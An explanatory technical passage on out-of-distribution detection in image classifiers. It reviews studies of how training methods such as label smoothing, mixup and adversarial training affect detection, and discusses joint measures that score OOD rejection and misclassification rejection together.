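Some evidence suggests that more accurate classifiers are also better detectors, in which case developers could simply improve the classifier. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images for testing OOD detection, cutting the training data lowered both accuracy and detection. Detection fell most for near- and far-OOD inputs, and less for synthetic inputs and those least related to the ID data.

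Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in training method. They used eight OOD datasets. Among networks up to the accuracy of the standard one, 76.19%, detection tended to improve with accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38. Among the more accurate networks the correlation was −0.08, and across all 56 it was 0.04.

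The positive correlation among the less accurate networks may not apply to ordinary classifiers. Most of those networks came from adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. This training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. The negative correlation among the more accurate networks is statistically clear but very weak, so a developer can't predict detection from accuracy in this range, and an additional point of accuracy doesn't noticeably worsen detection.

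The interaction between network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either by itself. The type of OOD data explained the most, 34%. ReAct did very well on the standard network but lost much of its advantage on networks trained with other methods. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.7% lower on those networks than on the standard one. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks with heavily modified training.

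The newer of two trained ResNet-50 versions in the torchvision software library is more accurate but much worse at detection with some scores. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) traced this drop to two training techniques: label smoothing and mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. They trained smaller networks with one new technique at a time and found that these two lowered detection considerably, while most of the others had little effect.

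Both techniques discourage the network from giving any class a very high logit, and they lower the highest logit by a larger proportion on ID pictures than on OOD pictures. For example, if the highest logit falls by 40% from 10 on an ID picture and by 20% from 8 on an OOD picture, the new values are 6 and 6.4. A detector that flags low logits would then rate the ID picture as more likely to be OOD. This can happen without any change in the predicted classes.

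Because the damage is mostly in the logits, retraining only the last layer without the two techniques repairs much of it. Xiong and colleagues call this AugDelete. For training from scratch they propose AugRevise, which drops label smoothing and adds a loss that keeps the logits of ordinary pictures above those of blended ones. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with AUROC averaged over near- and far-OOD collections, the results were:

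| Training | ID accuracy | AUROC, highest logit | AUROC, KNN | AUROC, NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 76.18% | 83.02% | 80.64% | 86.68% |
| Newer version | 80.92% | 72.84% | 79.91% | 65.77% |
| Newer version with AugDelete | 80.31% | 83.08% | 79.91% | 77.54% |
| AugRevise | 77.70% | 84.77% | 82.56% | 87.17% |

The newer version of the network is 4.7 points more accurate than the older one. Its AUROC is 0.7 points lower with KNN, a trade that most developers would accept, but 21 points lower with NNGuide, which combines the logits with the similarity to nearby training pictures. AugDelete removes most of the conflict between accuracy and detection when the highest logit is the score, but the older network with NNGuide still detects better than the network repaired with AugDelete does with any score in the table.

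AugRevise does better than the older version in every column of the table, so better detection doesn't require lower accuracy than an ordinary classifier has. It is 3.2 points less accurate than the newer version, but that version trained for longer, so the table doesn't show whether one classifier can have both the best detection and the highest accuracy. On CIFAR-100, AugRevise raised accuracy from 77.26% to 82.10% and the AUROC of the highest logit from 80.36% to 83.69%.

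### Scoring both tasks together

A classifier can have better accuracy and better OOD detection than another, measured separately, and still do worse on the whole task. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier with one trained by CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. With handwritten digits as the OOD data, the CutMix classifier had slightly higher accuracy and a better AUROC. But its confidence was less useful for identifying its own errors, and the ordinary classifier scored higher when they measured the whole task at once.

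Their system uses two scores with separate thresholds, one for detecting OOD inputs and one for detecting likely errors, and accepts an input only if it passes both. If $N$ is the number of ID inputs, $A$ the number of inputs accepted, and $T$ the number of ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, the joint measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{A + N},$$

taken at the best pair of thresholds. An accepted OOD input raises $A$ without raising $T$, and so does an accepted misclassification. Rejecting a correctly labelled ID input lowers $T$. A companion measure averages the error rate over different shares of accepted ID inputs.

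This makes systems easier to rank, but it fixes how much each kind of error counts, and the result depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test. In the illustration, where the second system detects better, we can assume that accuracy on accepted inputs is 80% for the first system and 75% for the second. If half the test inputs are OOD, $F_1$ at the given thresholds is 70.5% for the first system and 72.4% for the second. If a tenth are OOD, it is 77.0% and 73.0%, and the ranking reverses. Franc and colleagues note that OOD inputs often make up more than half of standard test sets, which is unrealistically high, and prefer measures that don't depend on this share.

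In Li, Sha and colleagues' tests, adding a second score helped mainly with far-OOD inputs. For an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, the highest softmax probability alone gave an $F_1$ of 67.4% with near-OOD inputs and 57.0% with far-OOD inputs. Adding the best second score for each type of input raised these to 67.7% and 59.2%. A second score cannot lower the best possible $F_1$, because the developer can set its threshold so that it rejects nothing.

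The choice of thresholds can matter more than adding a second score. When both thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then tested on handwritten digits, $F_1$ was 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single score. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, but a developer couldn't have found them without knowing what the OOD inputs would be.

Improving general training raised the joint measure more than adding a second score did. SURE+ alters training pictures in two ways, uses an optimiser that favours stable solutions, and averages the network's weights over training. It uses no outliers. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, and with the softmax score alone, $F_1$ rose to 70.7% for near-OOD and 61.4% for far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet, with a large pretrained transformer, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.5% and both $F_1$ values rose by about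 1.7 points.

Higher accuracy didn't always improve detection. RegMixup alone raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 2 points and near-OOD $F_1$ by 1.4, but lowered far-OOD $F_1$ by 2, which fits Xiong and colleagues' findings about mixup. Li, Sha and colleagues leave training with outliers to future work, so their comparison doesn't include OE or MCD.
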